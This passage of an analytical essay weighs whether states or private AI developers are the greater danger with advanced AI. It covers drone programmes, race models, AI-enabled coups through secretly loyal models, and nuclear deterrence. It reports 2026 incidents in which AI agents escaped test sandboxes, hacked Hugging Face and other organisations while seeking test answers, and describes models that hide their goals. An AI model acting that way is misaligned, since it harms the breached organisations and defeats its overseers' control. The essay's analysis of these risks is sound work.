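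The next programme, Drone Dominance, has $1.1 billion to spend on small attack drones. In June 2026 it was also behind. The Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones against a forecast of 30,000, and only one company had completed its order, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). (Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, gives 30,000 as the number bought, which may be the original plan.)

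Three months later, the Army had fielded 10,000 drones and was fielding another 30,000, enough for every squad, as MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reported. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second competition. That is far more than the earlier hundreds, but observers estimated that early in the programme Ukraine was already using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month, a rate at which the Army's 40,000 would last four months.

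The Army also had more drones than people who could fly them. The colonel in charge told reporters that it could operate drones at platoon level throughout the force but had not yet qualified pilots in the squads, particularly for flying while an enemy jams the signal.

#### Chatbots

The Pentagon has moved much faster with AI software, which it buys from private companies. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models, and two months later the platform had a million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By May, Smith reported, the department had about 1.5 million AI users, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier. In July the platform had more than 100,000 custom AI agents, programs that staff had set up for particular tasks, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). By September it had over two million users in a single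 week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). That was roughly two thirds of the approximately three million people the Pentagon had offered it to.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials will never learn to use AI. But they may include people who asked only one question, and only about half a million users count as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that early users praised the platform mainly for writing memos, making slides and drafting award citations, and that some doubted it did much for military strength. Ding and Dafoe would probably not be surprised, since adding electric lights to warships also left the ships mostly the same.

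### Keeping AI secret

Replicator is also a modest test of how well the government keeps secrets. In December 2023, Hicks met industry executives off the record in California, and within days at least three of them complained anonymously to Politico. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, had no authority to classify anything, so another office had to write its security guide, which was not ready until the following spring.

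Still, the Pentagon named only a few of the systems it had chosen, and more than two years after the launch outsiders did not know the total. It kept the details it cared about out of the newspapers, but foreign spies may have obtained them, since successful espionage seldom becomes public. AI may be harder to protect than a drone programme because its most valuable part is a file, and a thief who copies it has a working model. By contrast, the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after stealing atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project.

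A government that cannot keep secrets is less likely to stay far ahead of other states, but its leaks also spread the same capability to others, including governments that could never have built it. This should reassure people who fear American domination, but not those who live under a repressive government with good spies.

### Wasteful is not the same as weak

Many of the examples above are about waste, but a state can waste a great deal and still be stronger than anyone else. This reply appeared in an old online discussion of *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (December 2013), in which Tomasik gave governments a "decent chance" of being the first to build artificial general intelligence.

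In the discussion, a defender of this view granted that governments may be inefficient and that the American military has sometimes performed badly, as in Vietnam and Iraq. But he argued that nobody would dare to fight it, and that a government's AI might be just as formidable. The sceptic agreed that the weapons were powerful but asked whether a market would have produced them more efficiently, and suggested comparing government space programmes with private ones. The defender answered that efficiency might not matter, because governments would ban private work on anything so dangerous. He accepted a further objection that governments might not recognise the danger.

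The defender has been wrong so far about who would build advanced AI, since companies lead and no government has banned their work. But he was right that inefficiency is the wrong measure of power. A government is wasteful if a better organisation could have done more with the same money, and GAO uses leading companies for that comparison. Its strength, however, depends on how it compares with its opponent. A state that spends $300 billion on weapons and wastes half of it still gets more than a perfectly efficient rival with $100 billion, and the rival probably wastes some of its money too.

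This reply addresses wasted money much better than wasted time. A rich state can overpay for everything and still win, but a bigger budget will not restore an effective lead lost through delay. The strongest version of the capacity objection is therefore that governments are too slow. That is a serious objection against a foreign rival with its own AI, at least until governments get faster. Slowness does much less to protect people from their own government, which can spend several years building a surveillance system because it has no competitor.

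### The danger of an incompetent government

Even an incompetent government can do people great harm by accident or in a hurry.

Suppose a secret police force wants to find 10,000 dissidents among 50 million adults. It buys an AI system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system's list would contain 9,000 dissidents and about 500,000 other people, so over 98% of the names would be wrong. A competent force would notice this and check the names before acting, but an incompetent one might start arresting the people listed.

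Something similar has happened with much simpler technology. From 2015, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with an average of their annual income, and automatically demanded repayment when the two did not match. People with irregular work often earn more or less than their average in a given fortnight, and hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe. Causing this harm did not require skill with software or any intention to cause it. The government conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful.

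Haste can also make it harder for overseers to catch such mistakes. In June 2026, Pentagon officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Lawmakers rely on those reports to find out what the Pentagon is doing, so if nobody checks the drafts carefully, any mistakes in them will mislead Congress too.

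Competition between states makes haste more likely. Shulman (2011) argued that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would be more likely to take the lead in an AI arms race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

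Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the trailing team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. If it instead wins by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, its expected payoff is about s − d. Cutting safety pays more whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety down to d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.4.

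A less skilful team can be dangerous even if it loses, because the threat that it will skip precautions is enough to make the leader skip them too. Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. A badly run government can therefore make everyone less safe just by trying to catch up.

The disaster in this model is closer to loss of control than to deliberate misuse. Real governments also do not know exactly how far ahead they are, and companies can race in the same way. But skipping safety tests takes no competence, so even a state that cannot recruit good researchers or reorganise its ministries can decide to do it.

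## The case that large private developers are the greater danger

If governments are too slow to do much with advanced AI, the companies that build it may be better placed to misuse it. They have the models, many of the best experts and the computers to run a great many copies. They can also use each new model before anyone else.

Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A few months make little difference while progress is steady. But if AI began doing most AI research, a slightly newer model might be far more capable, and its developer would have it while every government still had the old one. The developer would also need less time to put the model to work, because its staff would already know how to use it. So a company's effective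 lead over a government could be much longer than the delay before release.

### How a few people could seize power with AI

Even without AI, a small part of an army can sometimes take over a country. Davidson explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they support whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won.

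However, the plotters need some soldiers at the start, and later officials and workers to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

Like Amodei, Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people. Its April 2025 report is concerned with systems that surpass the top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning. Such systems were far beyond anything available at the time. The report describes three risk factors.

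An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want further ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. Nobody in the scenario is planning a coup, but the AI has replaced the employees who might have stopped the head of the company from staging one.

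AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the people they appear to serve. A chief executive whose researchers were all obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until an army bought a system that would obey him instead of the army's generals. Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought says that in 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to detect, and that it would have been hard to build into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

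Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers at the frontier. Many researchers at each company now need the best models to do their jobs, but a company that automated those jobs could give only its leaders access. Those leaders might then be able to hide how capable the models were.

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Two of those three groups work for governments, so its report is better evidence that private developers are a serious danger than that they are the greater one. Company heads are the most worrying source of secret loyalties, because they control how their models are trained. A president might not need secrecy, since as commander-in-chief he could openly ask for military AI that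 obeys him. Davidson thinks current American law might allow this.

Forethought proposes safeguards to make each of these routes harder. Developers would train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would examine models and their training data, and security measures would guard against senior executives as well as outsiders. Governments would buy military AI from several developers and make sure that no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would also share their strongest capabilities with enough people, including legislators and auditors, that no small group had exclusive access.

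Forethought admits that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. It replies that removing some of them requires other people's consent, and that many would-be usurpers may act only if they get an easy chance. The second reply seems plausible for an executive who drifts into having too much power, but it is less reassuring about someone who has wanted power all along.

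### What companies lack, and how they have obtained it

The obvious objection is that companies have no army and no right to tax or imprison anyone, and that few people would accept being ruled by a company. Amodei ranked AI companies last among his four threats for much the same reasons. Forethought agrees that an attempt to build a private army would fail today, because it would take many people and a long time, and a government would notice and shut it down.

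But companies have overcome these obstacles before, and the English East India Company went furthest. It began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter and a monopoly on trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, partly because it had secretly won over one of his commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces, and it used the money to pay for more soldiers. By the early 1800s it had an army of around 200,000.

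The East India Company had armed force, legal authority and tax revenue, all of which AI companies lack. However, its power depended on states from the start. The English crown gave it its charter, and a Mughal emperor later gave it the right to collect taxes. Parliament tightened its supervision of the company from 1773, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. Obedient machines would not rebel, so an AI company that somehow obtained an army of them might be harder to remove.

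American industrialists of the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid growth after the Civil War, mostly influenced the government instead of replacing it. In 1892 the Carnegie Steel Company sent about 300 private Pinkerton agents to break a strike at Homestead, Pennsylvania. The strikers forced the agents to surrender, but the governor sent thousands of state militia, and the company won. Two years later, the federal government sent soldiers against a railway strike on the advice of its attorney general, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer whom a railway was still paying.

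Companies have also helped install friendly governments abroad. In 1911 the American banana trader Sam Zemurray financed an armed expedition to Honduras led by a former president, Manuel Bonilla. Bonilla regained the presidency and granted Zemurray generous concessions.

These cases show that a company doesn't need its own army if it can get a state to use one on its behalf. An AI developer might do this by making the government dependent on its models, or by backing a politician who would protect it. The company would then depend on the government's competence, so the capacity objection would apply to it too, unless AI could do the work of the slow ministries it had captured.

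The history also makes the two dangers harder to rank. If a company and a president seized power together, the company might provide the AI while the president provided the legal authority, and asking which was the real threat would make little sense.

### States and developers compared

The comparison is easiest for the United States, which has the leading developers and whose government publishes many figures. Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no national government running a frontier AI project as of June 2025. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket and AI company) at nearly $4 trillion in June 2026.

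| | Leading developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to build | Companies made over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025 | Bostrom knew of no government project at the frontier in June 2025 |
| Computing power | Own or rent the data centres that train and run the best models | Can regulate or seize data centres on their territory, but most have few of their own |
| Money | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth nearly $4 trillion in June 2026 | The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, including roughly $200 billion on research and development |
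| Armed force | Security guards | Police and armies, and in nine countries nuclear weapons |
| Legal authority | Property rights and contracts | Can make laws, tax, investigate and imprison |
| Outside checks | Courts, regulators, investors and competitors | Courts, legislatures and voters in democracies, but much weaker checks in autocracies |
| Speed | New models every few months | Just over 12 years for an average major American weapon programme, but only months to give chatbots to a million Pentagon staff |

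A company can't spend its market value the way a government can spend its budget. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, about the same as the Pentagon's budget for small attack drones. The US government could easily afford that. But Forethought says data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, as much as the whole federal research budget or more, and private investors are already paying for them.

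Developers are better at building AI and move faster than states, but states control armed force and the law. Which of them is the greater danger depends largely on which could more easily get what it lacks. A government can buy AI openly and has some power to compel a company to supply it. A company that wanted an army would have to raise one in secret or capture a government that already had one. This suggests that states have the easier route, at least while AI progress is slow enough for officials to see what is happening.

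### What the 2026 incidents say about developers' competence

Developers are good at building AI, but several incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether they can control it. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards. The models broke out of their isolated systems and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days.

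OpenAI had plenty of warning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected unusual activity on the 19th and disclosed its part in the attack two days later. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

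Anthropic had similar problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Anthropic revealed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, explains that in some such incidents models broke through the barriers around them. In others, someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open, while the models' instructions said they were in a simulation. Models in the second situation had some reason to think their targets were not real.

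An OpenAI agent doing research broke into a national health database in Australia, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, and the public learned of it in September. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be minor.

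California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these cases public. IBTimes UK adds that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company allegedly detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours.

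These failures show that OpenAI could build agents able to get past its own security but could not direct them to stick to the test. Many government programmes also lack the ability to direct their work. This weakens the assumption that private developers are competent and only governments blunder. It doesn't show that a government would do better, because no government is known to run a comparable laboratory.

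The incidents are poor evidence that AI companies want to dominate anyone. OpenAI did not order the attack, and it had nothing to gain from hacking a company that much of its industry relies on. The agents don't seem to have been seeking power. They were looking for the answers to their test, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incidents are examples of losing control of AI, while the concern that private developers might try to rule is about misuse.

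The failures do matter indirectly for misuse. A company that takes two months to deal with agents escaping from their tests might also be slow to notice an insider tampering with a model's loyalties. But it would be rash for an executive to rely on agents in a coup if he could not trust them to take a test honestly.

They also show how much outsiders depend on a developer's cooperation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had started in May. State governments have more power to demand answers. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that also wanted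 an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). These actions came after the damage, but they show that even the largest developers still had to answer to the law in 2026.

### Public ownership or open investment

Some people want the public to own the AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He objects to a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That seems unfair, since a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller disasters legal.

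Ackerman is more convincing about secrecy. Some AI researchers say that their work could kill everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are right or are helping to sell shares. He also worries that the state will find it harder to act later. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece in his newsletter, Forever Wars, argues that only the state has enough power to stand up to the companies, and that they are trying to make it dependent on them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) adds that the owners should get no compensation.

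Sam Altman, the chief executive of one of those owners, has some sympathy for public control. In March 2026 he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He added that he didn't know, and that a government project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. He also called for a close partnership between governments and AI companies, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He stopped short of asking for nationalisation, and a podcast host quoted by Futurism thought he did not want it, at least for now.

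A serious problem with Ackerman's plan is that it would give the technology to the same government whose security agencies he distrusts. Forethought warns that putting all frontier development into one government project could give a few officials exclusive access to the technology. In one of its scenarios, a president uses such a project to get rid of the legislature.

Bostrom would keep AGI development in companies but let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government, presumably the American one, would set safety rules and could block dangerous products. It would promise not to seize the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. He calls this open global investment and thinks the present situation roughly resembles it.

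Bostrom's main argument about power is that the company and the government would hold something like a dual veto. The company could refuse to build what the government wanted, and the government could stop the company from deploying what it had built, so a would-be dictator would need to control both. A secret state project might have much weaker checks. He points out that Harry Truman, though vice-president, did not learn about the Manhattan Project until he became president.

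Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer, because an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is still extremely unequal.

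This comparison makes open investment look better than it is, because owning shares is not the same as controlling a company. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others, which could go to founders, carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely. But founders usually want to keep control, and a company that let them would be much closer to the private dictatorship that people fear.

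The model also resembles the East India Company in who would own shares. Bostrom wants political and economic elites to invest so that they have a personal reason to oppose any government attempt to take the company over. Many members of the British Parliament owned East India Company shares, which gave them a reason to protect it. Investors who could stop a president from seizing an AI company might also stop a legislature from regulating it properly.

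Very rapid AI progress could also weaken the dual veto. Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation would then be too slow, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company or even forming a public-private partnership. That would help officials keep up, but the more closely the company and the government worked together, the less each could check the other.

He leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might prefer one, because a developer without close rivals can pause for safety without being overtaken. Armstrong and his colleagues' model of an AI race supports this view, since extra teams in the model can make a disaster more likely. Someone who mainly fears a coup should prefer several companies, for the reasons Forethought gives.

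Governments may settle for part-ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Donald Trump said there was "something very interesting" about the idea of the government taking shares in them, according to *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan). Sanders wanted the government to have 50%, but by July OpenAI was considering giving it 5%, according to *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026).

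Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small public stake could make AI companies more legitimate by giving citizens a share of the profits. Because a government would then be the companies' shareholder, customer and regulator at once, he wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with limited voting rights, according to a summary of the paper. Those limits would make the stake harder for politicians to misuse, but also a weak check on the company. A fund with few votes could pay every citizen a dividend and still be unable to stop a chief executive from training an AI to obey only him.

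## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive against other states

The argument about state misuse assumes that advanced AI gives its holder a decisive advantage. Such an advantage over other countries is far from certain. The strongest have nuclear weapons, and they may be able to steal the leader's AI or sabotage its work before it gets too far ahead.

### From faster research to military power

The best-known case for a decisive lead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects companies to build AI that can do AI research, which would start the self-improvement that I. J. Good described. This could soon produce superintelligence, which its owner could apply to every other field, including weapons. He concludes that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan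 Trap*, 2024).

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI can do world-class AI research 100 times as fast as a person. If its owner ran 10,000 copies, they would supply as much labour as a million human researchers. Progress would speed up much less than the increase in labour, presumably because researchers also need computers for their experiments. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

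A lead of a few months could become decisive if the leader's research sped up enough. If it ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, which is longer than the three-year gap that Amodei compared to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

The size of the lead would depend on how suddenly this acceleration began. Pimpale explains that in the early 2010s many people expected AI to work by explicit logic and search, without lengthy training. Such a system might have gone from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. Today's language models need long training, so Pimpale expects the same change to take months or years at best. Several developers could then be speeding up at once, and none would be far ahead of the others even though each had far better AI than the year before.

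The leader would also have to turn better AI into better weapons. Pimpale reports that critics of the idea point out that a new weapon may need a lot of power and many physical experiments, and may not work well with an army's existing equipment. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity suggests that such changes can take decades. Aschenbrenner's route is probably fastest for cyberattacks, which are made of software, and slowest for anything that has to be built in a factory.

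### The nuclear condition

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to do two things to give a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, or attack the project once they saw where it was heading. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence have to assume it would do both, without themselves claiming that it would do either.

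A rival's nuclear deterrent is hard to overcome because the threat of even a small retaliation can deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. The state leading in AI would therefore need to be confident, before attacking, that it could destroy or block almost every nuclear weapon its rival had.

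If a country has 100 nuclear missiles and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all 100 is about 37% (0.99^100), so at least one would probably get through. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each missile, the attacker would face a nearly 10% risk that at least one got through.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by destroying their infrastructure in a cyberattack. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome their nuclear weapons too. Subnuclear dominance would be a serious threat to much of the world, because most countries have no nuclear weapons, though many have an ally that does. But it would not be enough for the United States to dominate China or Russia, or for either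 to dominate the United States.

80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, a podcast interview with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describes three ways AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent. It could help an attacker find and destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks leaders use to command them, or improve missile defence.

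Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for them. AI could probably pick out faint traces that people would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues call a technology that would reveal submarines a "transparent ocean". But somebody would still have to place sensors across huge stretches of ocean, and the attacker would need to know where every submarine was at once. Mobile missile launchers on land look more exposed because AI can search satellite images quickly, though their owners can hide them in tunnels or build decoys.

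An attack on command systems would leave the weapons intact but prevent anyone from ordering their use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that autonomous weapons might knock out command centres especially quickly. AI could also try to hack them, but the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts this would work. He argues that an AI would have no reliable way into computers with no outside connection, and that Russia has not managed to disable Ukrainian society despite having every reason to use its best cyberattacks.

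Isolating a computer does not make it completely safe. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges by infecting isolated computers, probably from a USB drive. But nuclear powers have also planned for losing their leaders. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead.

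Missile defence means shooting down the weapons after launch. AI might help to tell real warheads from decoys, but a country would still need enough interceptors, and its rival could often add missiles or decoys more cheaply. Defences would work better against the few missiles that survived a first strike, so a rival may see building defences as preparation for such a strike. This danger worried the United States and the Soviet Union enough that they restricted missile defences by treaty in 1972, though the United States withdrew in 2002.

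Specialists disagree about how safe all this makes nuclear deterrence. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide and launch than to find and stop. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that AI probably won't end mutually assured destruction. But Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could weaken deterrence, and notes that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading nuclear scholars warned in 2006, long before modern AI, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and that they stood by this 17 years later.

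The sceptics seem right about a country whose AI is only a few months ahead. Their case is weaker for a country with a superintelligence that has done the equivalent of decades of research, because they argue from what is difficult with present technology.

A lead in AI could also be dangerous without being decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that a rival could find a country's weapons might undermine deterrence. The country might then keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice and mistake ambiguous signs for an attack. A government with a lead in AI could therefore help to start a nuclear war even if it had no real prospect of ruling the world.

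### Military superiority and political control

Weisiger also argues that AI would help less on the battlefield than people expect. In war, each side learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for instance, depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had seen through the deception sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AI might have found Germany's best plan, but that plan could still have failed.

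Greater speed would not guarantee victory either. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming equipment and nets, and any system that gives one side a significant advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. An army that relied on AI would keep losing machines and need factories to replace them. Weisiger expects such an army to do very well against one unprepared for modern war, as the Americans did against Iraq in 2003. He expects smaller gains against an advanced army without AGI, partly because less capable AI would already provide much of the speed.

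This is a good reply to the idea of AI as a brilliant general, but a weaker one to the idea of AI as a huge staff of weapons researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. They think a country that alone had it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But that comparison overstates the role of technology, because Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war.

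Winning a war also does not give the winner political control. Weisiger says a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan. He doubts that AI propaganda would have helped, because no message, however well written, can persuade people to act against their core interests. People who suspected that a message came from an enemy's AI might even resist harder. Nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, so he thinks even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly might not win everyday disputes.

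However, an occupier with advanced AI might have advantages that the United States lacked in Iraq and Afghanistan. An army of drones would let it avoid the troop deaths that helped turn American voters against those wars, and surveillance of every resident would make an insurgency much harder to organise. The strong evidence these wars provide about human armies therefore applies less to armies of machines.

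### Why a large lead is hard to gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any country would get far enough ahead in AI to try to dominate the others. They imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. Progress may be continuous enough that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect one country to win seem to think that at some level, a country will be able to defeat any other that is a single level behind.

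They also give reasons to expect small gaps. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up with the frontier may be easier than pushing it forward. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation.

A rival could close the gap even faster by stealing the leader's model, if it had people who could run and improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale that rates an AI company's security from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it could hold off even a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 the general view was that AI companies were at level 2 or 3 and could not reach 4 or 5 within a few months.

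But theft would only partly close the gap. If China stole the best American model, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, because it has much less computing power. The stolen model would also soon be out of date, especially if AI research accelerated. A thief who stole the newest model every six months would never be more than six months behind, which is a modest gap at today's pace but a large one if the leader's research ran ten times as fast.

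An intelligence explosion might give one country a large lead before anyone could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid development would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that does not control its AI has no decisive advantage. That risk makes it less likely that any country would win, but it is hardly reassuring, and their argument does not apply if the leader keeps control.

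Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive lead also affect whether a country should race. They score the outcomes for two countries that can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Supporters of racing would give 4 points to a country that races alone, and 2 points to each if both race. With those scores, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

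Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a shared race to 1, because of the risks, and the score for racing alone to 3, because a lead may not be decisive. With these scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They say only the order of the scores matters, but their conclusion depends on racing alone being no better than mutual restraint. Someone who thought racing alone was even slightly better would again conclude that a country should always race.

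### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers would not let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. If a state seemed likely to gain one, others would disable its project, and every state that understood this would hesitate to try. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction.

A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage the training, for instance by having an insider tamper with the data, so that the finished model performed badly. If that was not enough, it might openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station with cyberweapons. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the data centre or threaten something else that its rival valued.

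Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this situation because data centres are hard to protect. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

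The main objection is that this standoff depends on conditions that may not last. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it is stable only if countries can see what their rivals are building and can sabotage it. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but poor enough for foreign governments to get in. They think countries can probably see enough while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and training spread over many sites to eventually make big data centres unnecessary. Sabotage might then delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

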